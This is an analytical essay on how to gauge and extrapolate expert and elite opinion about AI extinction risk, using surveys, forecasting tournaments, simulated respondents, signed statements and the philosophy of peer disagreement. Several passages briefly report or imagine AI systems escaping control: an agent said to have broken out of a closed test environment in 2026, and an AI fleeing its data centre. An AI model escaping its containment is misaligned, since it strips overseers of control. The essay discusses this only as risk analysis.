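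Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this method on questions whose answers would become known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This result is good evidence that predicting other people's forecasts can make people as careful as predicting events does. The study doesn't show that the method works on questions about extinction, where whole groups may share the same error.

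The method can also reward people for hiding what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081 for reporting 10% and none for reporting 1%, so she will report 1%. She would report 10% only if she thought the other group had seen the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion. If everyone in both groups reasons as she does, they could all report 1% and score perfectly while privately believing 10%.

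This is less of a problem when the aim is to find out what the other group thinks, as in Beckstead's method. Analysts could predict the median answer scientists and officials will give at the end of a deliberative poll on AI, and the organisers could score the predictions as soon as the poll finished. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose similar scoring for other judgements that lack an objective check, such as how insightful an explanation is. A record of scores would help in choosing between analysts like the two whose estimates for Muehlhauser's ten trusted people were 40% and 15%.

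### Language models as stand-ins for people

A language model could make such guesses for much less money. A researcher describes a person to the model, for example by age, education, occupation and politics, and has it answer survey questions as that person would. Repeating this for a thousand descriptions produces a simulated survey. For a more detailed simulation, the researcher gives the model a long interview with the person, or the person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, instead of the short description. To test the simulation, the researcher needs the same people's real answers to questions the model hasn't seen.

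In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. It matched about 69% of the answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The model was therefore about 69 / 81 ≈ 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. With only demographic information instead of the transcripts, it reached about 71% on the same measure.

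Language models did less well in a larger set of tests in 2025. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans from their answers to about 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, no better than those of a model given only demographic descriptions. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2.

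A model can score well on accuracy even if its guesses reveal very little about individuals. Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers lie 25 points from 50 on average. A model that always answers 50 will be off by 25 points on average, which counts as 75% accuracy if accuracy means closeness on the scale. Because its answers never vary, they can't indicate who is more worried than whom. Telling people apart matters a lot for extrapolation, because the analyst has to know which of them would change their minds.

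Models have done better at predicting how groups react to information. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate responses to 70 survey experiments in which Americans read different messages. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was about as high for experiments that researchers hadn't published when the model's training ended. The model tended to exaggerate the effects, so it was more useful for ranking messages than for estimating how much each would change people's responses. Predicting these effects is closer to estimating s than anything else language models have done, but few of the experiments required people to reconsider a complicated question on which experts disagree.

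Simulated answers also vary too little. When James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT imitate respondents to a survey of American voters, its average answers were often close to the real ones, but the simulated people differed from one another much less than the real respondents did. Small changes in wording altered the results, as did running the same instructions a few months later. Too little variety would be a serious flaw in a simulation of opinion on AI risk, because a simulated survey in which every researcher answered between 8% and 12% would reproduce the median of 10% from the latest AI Impacts round but miss the quarter of respondents who gave 25% or more.

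A model playing an AI researcher might also get the median right just by reproducing a number from its training data, since news reports and forum posts have repeated the AI Impacts results many times. Someone could mistake this for knowledge of how researchers think, and then trust the model to predict what they would think after 80 hours of reading. For trusted elites who have never considered the question, the training data may contain no answers to reproduce, and the model could fall back on a stereotype, as the foreign-policy elites did.

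No published study appears to have compared the estimates of AI catastrophe given by simulated AI experts or elites with those of real people. The tests so far mostly involve ordinary Americans and familiar topics, and they used models weaker than today's. A proper test would interview researchers, officials and business leaders, have the model predict their estimates before and after a briefing, and then collect their actual estimates at both points. The questions would have to be new, so that the model couldn't have read the answers. Until someone does this, researchers can use a simulated panel to find objections to include in a briefing, but its probabilities shouldn't count as evidence of what informed people believe.

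## What elites have said about AI risk since 2013

Guesses about how trusted people will come to see AI take years to check, but the earliest are now old enough. In 2013, Muehlhauser's *Elites and AI* collected opinions on whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI well. Many more elites have since spoken publicly about the danger from AI, and their statements let us roughly check what people expected of them.

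### Optimists and pessimists in 2013

Muehlhauser's answer was "probably not". He and two interns had gathered quotations they happened to find, and he warned that these represented no particular group and weren't strong evidence. Most came from writers in or near the LessWrong community, such as Yudkowsky, Hanson and Dai, and hardly any from people Beckstead would have counted as elites. Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, came closest to being an elite. He thought people had been dishonest with themselves about nuclear weapons, but he took hope from the unilateral US decision to give up biological weapons.

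One reader called the sample "very locally biased". Another doubted that anyone quoted had met politicians, and relayed Google co-founder Sergey Brin's impression that politicians were thoughtful people who spent 90% of their effort fighting the other party. The collection therefore consists mainly of outsiders' guesses about elites.

Sinick was optimistic. People had used only two nuclear weapons in war although more than 10,000 existed, which was better than he would have predicted. He argued that an AI catastrophe would kill people alive today, so even leaders who didn't care about the distant future had a reason to prevent one. He also thought that powerful people tend to be more rational than others and that information about the danger would spread. In a related discussion, a doubter said that most computer scientists didn't care about AI risk, so he couldn't see why politicians would.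 Sinick answered that politicians have advisers who listen to scientists, and that scientists would become concerned well before anyone was close to building advanced AI.

Christiano expected serious observers to realise, perhaps years in advance, that AI with broadly human abilities was coming, so governments and researchers would pay more attention to safety. He also expected commercial incentives to help, because as long as companies couldn't control their systems well, they would gain about as much from better control as from greater ability. In the same document, though, he described ways this could go wrong.

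The economist James Miller thought that seeing the danger might not help. He imagined the United States and China each deciding whether to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of the AI destroying the world is 10% if both go slowly, 30% if one hurries and 40% if both do. A country that hurries beats a slower rival nine times in ten, and countries going at the same speed have equal chances. Each country's chance of surviving and winning the race is then:

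| | Rival goes slowly | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 45% | 7% |
| Hurry | 63% | 30% |

A country does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry and end up with 30%, although each could have had 45%. Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely but didn't explain why. Anna Salamon, a researcher at Muehlhauser's institute, gave a reason for more hope in reply to someone else. She said a country that had won the race for the atomic bomb would have profited from it, whereas nobody profits if an AI kills everyone.

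Dai thought some AI system would probably escape control eventually, even if research on controlling AI seemed to be going well. He thought there might be a "last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" to slow AI down, but expected it to come too late.

These guesses could all be right, though they seem to conflict. Sinick and Christiano mostly predicted that elites would notice the danger, Miller argued that they might race anyway, and Dai doubted that they would act in time.

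### Twelve names

By 2015 several famous people had said they were worried about AI, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Journalists answered that these people didn't work on AI and that real researchers weren't worried, usually quoting the same few sceptics, such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander (2015) responded by listing twelve prominent researchers who took the idea of superhuman AI seriously. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

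Alexander included only people who worked in AI or machine learning, held a senior academic post or had a strong record in industry, and had made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or about a "singularity", a point in the near future when machines rapidly overtake people. The last condition let in people who weren't afraid. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass humans by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn by trial and error, wanted social and legal preparations but thought ordinary humans would inevitably matter less. Some of the twelve people Alexander named would dispute being described as worried about catastrophe.

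Even a perfect list could only have refuted the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried. Twelve names don't show whether those twelve are the only worried researchers in the field or a small part of a worried majority. One reader added that many astrophysicists believe in life on Mars because believers are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that people can't dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader answered that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons. That's logically correct, but it applies equally to sceptics, so it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

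Alexander was uneasy about presenting the matter as a contest between two camps, because he thought both agreed that a few bright people should start working on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant danger called for some precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom reporters often cited as a sceptic, thought that even a small chance of disaster justified some effort. The people Alexander described disagreed mainly about how soon to prepare.

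### Signed statements from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it at first, including the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposes no policy and gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 90%.

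The philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan publicly disagreed, arguing, according to MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, that the threat comes from the people in a position to control AI and that research communities working on better-understood harms are the best protection. They disagreed about causes and remedies, so someone could agree with them and still think a catastrophe quite likely. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the probability of a catastrophe is tiny. The most honoured experts are therefore split two to one, but three people are too small a sample to tell anyone much.

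In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a much stronger statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again. So did former US Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, former national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people have signed.

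Mullen and Rice fit Beckstead's idea of an elite far better than anyone Muehlhauser quoted in 2013, and Bannon's signature shows support across political camps. The heads of the three companies signed in 2023 but not this time. They might have thought the risk had fallen, but more likely they objected to a ban, and they may still agree completely with the belief behind it.

Institutions have also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. This is a very broad coalition by American standards. But a union's leaders may sign because they are worried about jobs, and we can't tell from their signature what most members believe about extinction.

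The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* came from people who build AI systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories from OpenAI and other AI companies, and treats their appeal as a forerunner of the limits OpenAI proposed in November. If 20,000 people (an invented figure) had been free to sign, 5.7% of them would have signed. That would be a minimum for the share who agreed, since some sympathetic employees must have held back out of worry for their careers. It would not show how many of the other 94.3% had read the letter and rejected it.

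This is an extreme form of non-response bias. Unworried researchers who took the AI Impacts surveys could at least answer "0%" and lower the average, but they can only register disagreement with an open letter by writing another one.

### Company leaders and politicians in autumn 2026

By the end of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were asking for restrictions on their own industry. In September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather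 never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future by building it. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a second essay on slowing development at about the same time. In *AI #197*, part of his weekly newsletter on AI, Zvi says Amodei listed five things legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. A week earlier, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had warned that people could lose control of a self-improving system. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*, he rejected a "handover" of society to AI and said avoiding one probably required the whole industry to change course. He also strongly believed a good outcome was possible.

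Politicians reacted quickly to Wang's post. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton and asked whether the worry of leading scientists wasn't reason enough to act. This is close to what Sinick had predicted, because Sanders trusted people who had weighed the technical arguments and didn't claim to have weighed them himself. The imaginary analyst who guessed 15% for Muehlhauser's ten trusted people expected the same kind of deference. If elites do defer, their opinion will stay where it is until researchers' opinion changes, and may then change a lot without the elites having considered the arguments.

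The US administration has been less willing to restrict AI. In September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" it (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026) and signed an accord with technology executives that relies on voluntary controls. But the administration has acted on narrower dangers. In late November Zvi noted in *AI #196* a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a week later the government was urging companies to replace encryption that AI might soon help to break. Officials could support these measures whether they thought AI could cause a catastrophe or saw it as an ordinary security problem.

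### Statements that serve an interest

Company leaders have reasons to talk about AI's dangers even if they don't believe in them. Warning that a product may become uncontrollable also advertises its power, and shared limits would restrain competitors. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, just after publishing its own scores. Altman and Brockman said openly that they wanted common rules so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind.

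How much a statement reveals depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it without believing it. Suppose a company head who is seriously worried has an 80% chance of calling for shared limits, and one who isn't worried but wants to slow rivals down has a 50% chance. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely, and then hears a company head call for limits, should raise the probability that the company head is seriously worried to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

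An action that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of what a company's head believes than a statement is. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed environment, and described this as a real competitive sacrifice. If a worried head would do that 40% of the time and an unworried one 10% of the time, the pause raises the probability that the head is sincerely worried from 50% to 80%. This estimate is a guess, since a company might also pause to avoid lawsuits or regulation. People who gain nothing from their opinions, such as retired admirals, don't have a conflict of interest, but they usually know less about AI.

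### Surveys of executives and officials

Asking a random sample of legislators, senior officials and executives the same question about probability would avoid most of these problems. AI researchers have answered such a question in the AI Impacts surveys since 2022, but there is no equally well-known survey series for elites outside the field.

The most-cited poll of executives is from June 2023, when a Yale institute questioned 119 chief executives at a summit. 42% said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five or ten years, and 58% said this could never happen and they weren't worried. With so few people, the 42% figure has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The sample also included only people attending the summit. "Has the potential to" is weaker than "probably will", so an executive who put the risk at 1% could be among the 42%.

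The answers don't fit together well either. On another question, 58% of the executives said that talk of an AI catastrophe was not overstated. Since 58% also thought AI could never destroy humanity, at least 16% must have given both answers. Perhaps they were thinking of a smaller catastrophe. The executives may also have hardly considered the subject before they were asked.

The 2023 poll suggests that worry was common among business leaders soon after the release of ChatGPT, well before the heads of AI companies began asking for limits on superintelligence. It doesn't show what executives think in late 2026, after three more years of AI progress.

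### How the early guesses turned out

Sinick and Christiano were right that elites would notice AI risk. A presidential adviser, an admiral and the heads of the leading companies have publicly taken it seriously. Most of them did so when advanced AI of the kind Christiano described had not clearly arrived. The person who doubted that politicians would care if computer scientists didn't was also partly right, because many politicians began to care after computer scientists did.

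Companies now face the same incentive to race that Miller described for countries. OpenAI has argued that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have at times held back voluntarily, which a player in Miller's game would never do. Either his model leaves something out, such as fear of regulators or sincere concern about endangering the world, or the pauses were too short to affect who was ahead.

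Dai's "scramble" is a fair description of the autumn of 2026, but nobody can yet say whether he was also right that it would come too late. Christiano is less calm than he was, and appears in Zvi (2026), *AI #195*, among those warning that AI able to overthrow governments could arrive within a year if nobody slows down. His warning partly bears out his prediction that researchers would become more concerned, but he had hoped for much more than a year's notice.

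The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn described a future in which an AI tries to escape from its data centre and the public forgets within days, as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who studies the psychology of doing good, thought this implausible, because people understand oil spills but would fear worse from a new technology that grows more powerful every year. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, used the exchange to argue that writers on AI risk had wrongly assumed that people would pay little attention. OpenAI's leaders were still citing the September escape when they made their proposal two months later, so Schubert's guess looks better, at least for the industry, though this doesn't show whether the wider public remembers.

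Barnett also quoted Yudkowsky's 2017 claim that no event would make it socially safe to say that AGI was imminent, and that people who said so would fear looking foolish until the very end. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer announced that superintelligence was arriving, and members of Congress took him seriously. Yudkowsky was wrong about the embarrassment, unless the end is very near. He could still be right that people won't agree in time about what to do.

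None of this fairly tested the forecasters' skill. Forecasts without dates or probabilities can be counted as correct under a wide range of outcomes, and Muehlhauser had no systematic way of choosing whom to quote. But anyone who assumed in 2013 that elites would keep ignoring the subject was seriously mistaken.

### Arguments or events?

For extrapolated opinion, why elites changed their views matters more than how much they changed them. An analyst in 2013 could have shown elites only the evidence available then, but by 2026 elites also had thirteen years of new evidence, including systems that write software and agents that break out of test environments.

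Suppose ten trusted people put the risk at 10% in 2013 and at 30% in 2026. If the arguments account for the whole rise, a patient analyst could have produced it in 2013 by briefing them well. If the arguments account for none of it, the best estimate of their extrapolated opinion in 2013 would have been 10%. We can't tell which happened from the 2026 figure alone.

The main argument for AI risk is much older than elite concern about it. Alan Turing wrote in the early 1950s that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and his colleague I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Few elites paid attention for the next half-century, although most had probably never heard of either remark. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had known the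 field for decades, and evidence about the speed of progress changed his mind. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project likewise wanted to see an AI do something dangerous before they would worry much.

These clues suggest that elites became worried mainly because of events, not arguments. If so, an analyst in 2013 who predicted that elites would become worried soon after reading the arguments was probably wrong about the reason, even if the prediction seems to have come true. She would have had a better case for predicting that they would worry once AI systems became impressive. But some people, including Russell, responded to the arguments early, and others, including LeCun, have seen the same progress as Hinton and remained unworried. Individual cases can't show how a typical trusted person would have reacted.

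The makeup of the elite has also changed. Altman and Amodei were not prominent in 2013, and they became elites partly by building advanced AI. If people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to found AI companies, and those companies become important, elite opinion will shift even if nobody changes their mind.

### Would informed elites choose a halt?

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. In February 2024, Effective Altruism Forum readers argued about this in the comments on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a post about Altman's reported plan to raise trillions of dollars to make AI chips. Barnett thought Altman might believe that faster progress was good for people alive today. One reader objected that most of the public and the intellectual elite would want to be "very very cautious" about any technology with a 1% chance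 of causing extinction.

Barnett agreed that most people would say so in a survey, but thought the question misleading because it left out the benefits. If elites knew both the risks and the benefits, he argued, most of them would want to proceed with caution rather than stop or pause for many years. As evidence, he said that all the relevant governments wanted both innovation and safety rules after hearing from experts. He also distrusted surveys on unfamiliar subjects. Many people say they are wary of genetically modified food, for example, but eat it without much concern.

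The case for speed can be strong if only people now alive count. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year delay. Suppose the delay lowered the chance of extinction by five percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 400 million lives in expectation. Hurrying is better if advanced AI would have prevented all 600 million deaths, but the delay is better if AI would have prevented only half of them. The answer therefore depends largely on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, and nobody knows either number.

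The strongest reply in the thread was that ordinary people don't calculate like this. The commenter admitted he was guessing, but he thought people are risk-averse and would react badly to someone who proposed a 7% chance of extinction in exchange for reaching immortality slightly sooner. Another reader added that caring about the next generation is enough to make someone wary, without any special concern for the far future. Both points seem right to anyone who thinks everyone dying is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

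Barnett answered that OpenAI's leaders wanted safety as well as speed, so they differed from the public only in degree. He later argued that people would be more willing to continue if they heard that AI might cure their relatives' diseases and that the risk of extinction was only 1% or 2%. He may be right, but that risk figure is disputed, and people might answer differently if they heard that the median AI researcher says 10% and the median safety leader 25%.

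His evidence from governments is weaker than it looks. In Miller's race, both countries hurry even though they see a 40% chance of destruction and each would prefer that both go slowly. So a government that doesn't stop AI may think the risk is small, or may only think that its rivals won't stop. The comparison with food has a similar flaw. A shopper who fears genetically modified maize can buy something else, but refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from extinction, so the popularity of chatbots doesn't show that people accept the risk.

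Elite statements since 2024 partly support Barnett. Most people in power who want action are asking for limits, audits and standards, while calls for an outright ban have come mainly from scientists, campaigners and people who have left office. But Ansari is in office, and OpenAI's leaders now accept, at least in writing, that superintelligence might have to be delayed indefinitely, so the distinction between caution and a halt is less clear than when Barnett drew it.

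Barnett also gave a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States will adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful AI models. In 2023 he cited President Biden's executive order on AI safety as one of the clear signs that society was taking AI seriously. After a different party won the election, Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, although the experts advising Washington had not become less worried.

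## Testing whether a view is contrarian, and what the answer is worth

Suppose three people put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 10% and 90%, and each wants to know whether informed people would disagree. The answer depends partly on whom they ask and on whether those people answered the same question. Most published figures cover a wider outcome than extinction or a different period.

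### Three views against five groups

| Group | Published answers | 0.1% | 10% | 90% | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Quartiles 1%, 10%, 25% | Lowest quarter | Median | Highest seventh | No: adds disempowerment, sets no date |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Quartiles 14%, 25%, 50%; range 5% to 95% | Below everyone | Lowest quarter | Highest sixth | Partly: ends in 2100 but adds disempowerment |
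| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Median 3% | A thirtieth of the median | 3 times the median | 30 times the median | Yes |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Median 0.38% | A quarter of the median | 26 times the median | 237 times the median | Yes |
| Extrapolated elites | None | Probably low | Probably ordinary | Almost certainly high | Nobody has asked them |

The researchers' quartiles come from *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* by the political writer Richard Hanania. About 370 of the 1,489 researchers gave 1% or less, so the person at 0.1% isn't alone in giving a low estimate, though the quartiles don't show how many gave 0.1% or less.

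The quartiles and the mean together limit how many researchers can agree with the person at 90%. The lowest mean those quartiles allow is (0 + 1 + 10 + 25) / 4 = 9%, and the actual mean was 18.3%. Moving one answer from 25% to 90% adds 65 points, so the share at 90% or above is at most

(18.3 − 9) / 65 ≈ 14%.

The true share is probably much smaller, because this calculation makes every other answer as low as the quartiles permit.

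The mismatched wording makes 90% look less unusual than it is. Extinction by 2100 can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment at any time, so if the researchers are consistent, they would give the same or a lower answer to the narrower question. Lower answers would also make 0.1% less unusual and move 10% above the median. The safety leaders' answers might be lower too, so the person at 10% may be closer to the middle of that group than the table suggests.

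The tournament asked exactly the right question, but the medians don't show how widely the answers varied. A reader who went through its data reported that the middle 90% of answers from superforecasters and experts ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. That range includes both 0.1% and 10%, but 90% is far above it. In the adversarial collaboration, the highest final estimate among the 22 participants was 55%, for an outcome slightly broader than extinction.

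Opinion may have shifted since these groups answered. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). But someone could favour that whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, so the result can't be added to the table.

An analyst extrapolating elite opinion has to guess both what elites think now and how far they would move. If elites defer to some mixture of researchers, safety leaders and superforecasters, their answer will lie between the lowest and highest of the three groups' medians, 0.38% and 25%. Adding the six points by which Nate Soares moved his Harvard audience raises the top of the range to 31%. The safety leaders understand the arguments well, and 50 of the 59 gave less than 70%. That counts against someone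 at 90% who argues that elites would go much further if they really understood the arguments. Someone at 0.1% can point to the sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject and finished at 0.12%, although the organisers had chosen them for their scepticism.

Only the verdict on 90% is the same for every group. The person at 0.1% is close to the superforecasters but far below the safety leaders. The person at 10% agrees with the median researcher but looks alarmist to most superforecasters. Either could honestly claim to hold a mainstream view, or be accused of holding a contrarian one, depending on who chose the group.

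A few individuals' estimates can't change these verdicts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probability of doom as 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, above 95% for Yudkowsky and above 80% for Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. The person at 90% is not alone, but the list mixes definitions of doom and, like Alexander's twelve names, can't show how common a view is. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The person at 10% is less worried than he is, because her estimate covers more than seventy years.

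How far a view lies from the median also depends on the scale. In percentage points, 90% is about eight times as far from the researchers' median of 10% as 0.1% is. But the odds are 1 to 9 at 10%, 9 to 1 at 90%, and 1 to 999 at 0.1%. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, and going from 10% to 0.1% divides them by 111. On this scale, someone at 0.1% disagrees with the median researcher slightly more than someone at 90% does, so being only ten points away isn't enough to make her view moderate.

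### The methods compared

| Method | Reliability | Bias | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct surveys | Fairly steady from round to round, but small changes in wording can move dates by decades | Most people don't reply, and many round their answers | Best for placing a view among a large group today |
| Tournaments | Precise questions and repeated forecasts, but only one large tournament on extinction | Organisers recruit through their contacts, and many experts drop out | Show how accurate each group has been on short-run questions |
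| Debate studies | Results range from almost no movement in eight weeks to six points in an evening | Depend heavily on who takes part and who speaks | The only direct evidence of how far views move |
| Extrapolation | Two careful analysts can reach 15% and 40% from the same starting point | The analyst may choose the elite, and guess their reactions, to suit her own view | The only method that addresses what trusted people would think with her evidence |

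An analyst can take current opinions from surveys, use debate studies to estimate how those opinions would likely shift, and use forecasting tournaments to decide how much weight to give each group, since there is some reason to trust a group more if it forecasts well. If she extrapolates without these sources, she is relying on her own impressions for all three.

### Splitting the difference

Someone who finds out that her view is contrarian still has to decide whether to give it up. Philosophers have studied a simpler case, disagreement between "epistemic peers", who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. On the equal-weight view, each peer should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own.

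Gregory Lewis gives an example in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Adam and Beatrice argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all of the other's reasons. Adam still thinks the probability is 80%, and Beatrice still thinks it is 40%. An outsider who knows only that they are peers should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since the right answer can't depend on which of the two someone happens to be. If Adam moves to 60% and then raises his estimate again because the leaves look convincing to him, he counts the leaves twice, since he already considered them when he arrived at 80%.

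The main rivals to the equal-weight view are steadfast views, on which a person may sometimes keep her opinion after learning that a peer disagrees. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended a middle position, on which both the peer's opinion and the original evidence count. If Adam read the leaves correctly and Beatrice misread them, the leaves support 80%, and splitting the difference moves him away from the truth because of her mistake. This seems right to anyone who knows who made the mistake, but Adam doesn't know, and Beatrice thinks he made it. He could look the leaves up in a field guide, but there is nothing similar to consult about extinction, which makes the equal-weight view more attractive for AI than for trees.

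The advice to split the difference applies only among peers, though, and few people are peers on this subject. A machine-learning researcher knows more about how models work than a superforecaster does, and probably less about judging probabilities. The person at 90% has to decide how much each of these abilities matters before she can split the difference, and her views on AI will influence that decision.

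### Modesty

Lewis goes further than the equal-weight view. He thinks a person's own opinion should count for no more than anyone else's of similar quality, and for almost nothing beside an expert's. He compares the person's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, so the person's reading adds nothing to the expert's. His rule of thumb is to find the plausible expert group and believe what its members agree on, or have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. Beckstead offered his method only as practical guidance and allowed exceptions.

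Lewis expects people to resist and, like Beckstead, asks them how they are better than the experts. A critic may be less biased than the experts but know much less, and if she discredits one group of experts, another may take its place. Suppose the person at 90% says that AI researchers can't face the danger because their careers depend on the technology. That could be true, but the safety leaders have much less reason to play the danger down, and their median is 25%. The Philosopher reports a similar warning from Nathan Ballantyne, who writes about knowledge and its limits, that someone may think her opponents are biased because she habitually discounts her own biases.

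A person might instead think she has evidence that the experts lack. Lewis tells her to forecast what the experts would think if they had it, which is Beckstead's method, and then to publish the evidence and see whether they change their views. People who worry about AI have been publishing their arguments for more than a decade. Many experts have moved toward their view, but few have reached 90%, so anyone at 90% who relies on the familiar arguments should conclude that those arguments are weaker than they seem to her.

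For AI risk, the rule of thumb leads to uncertainty. Hanania says of the researchers' answers that "the field can't agree on anything", and a modest person should conclude that nobody knows the probability well. That counts against estimates of both 0.1% and 90%, since anyone who gives either is very confident about the outcome. Someone who says 10% is claiming to know less, though 10% could still be wrong.

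The standard philosophical objection to modesty is that it defeats itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis admits he has no elegant answer, but notes that other theories of how to form beliefs also run into trouble when applied to themselves. He proposes being modest about everything except modesty. A critic can fairly ask why he accepts that exception when he allows so few others, but the objection doesn't give anyone a reason to trust their own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI over other people's.

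A more practical objection is that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. Lewis answers that people should keep two probabilities, one for how things look to them and one that accounts for what others think. A researcher can spend her career on an idea that looks 80% likely to her while accepting that it is more likely to fail. Lewis's advice is sensible but probably difficult to follow, and he suspects that overconfidence helps some people do original work.

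### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky attacked modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) because he thought it amounted to a rule that people should judge their own reliability only by a very general description of themselves. Under this rule, someone who has studied common reasoning errors and practised avoiding them may consider only that she believes she reasons well. Cranks believe the same about themselves, so she should expect to be about as reliable as they are.

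Yudkowsky tried to show that the rule is absurd by applying it to dreams. People who are dreaming often think they are awake. If about a third of the times someone thinks she is awake are dreams, the rule allows her only a 67% probability of being awake now. But she has much stronger evidence that she is awake, because waking life has detail and order that dreams lack. She still has that evidence even though a dreamer might claim to have it too. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought people gave too much weight to the question "what if a crank said that?", because he thought no rule of reasoning could stop a determined crank from misusing it.

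Yudkowsky also asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man replied "just no", and Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say the same to physicists. Lewis has a better answer. He gives theism a probability of about 10%. He says most believers didn't reach their belief independently, so their numbers count for little, but too many thoughtful people believe for him to go much lower. Whether or not 10% is right, modesty doesn't require giving every person's opinion equal weight.

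Yudkowsky does defer to some people, but he thinks deference should depend on their track record and sees no reason to extend it to everyone. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs (money and effort that people can't get back and shouldn't let influence their decisions), although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise a class and see what happened. The lesson failed. He had understood her reasons and still trusted his own judgement, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking clearly. After that he hesitated to disagree with her.

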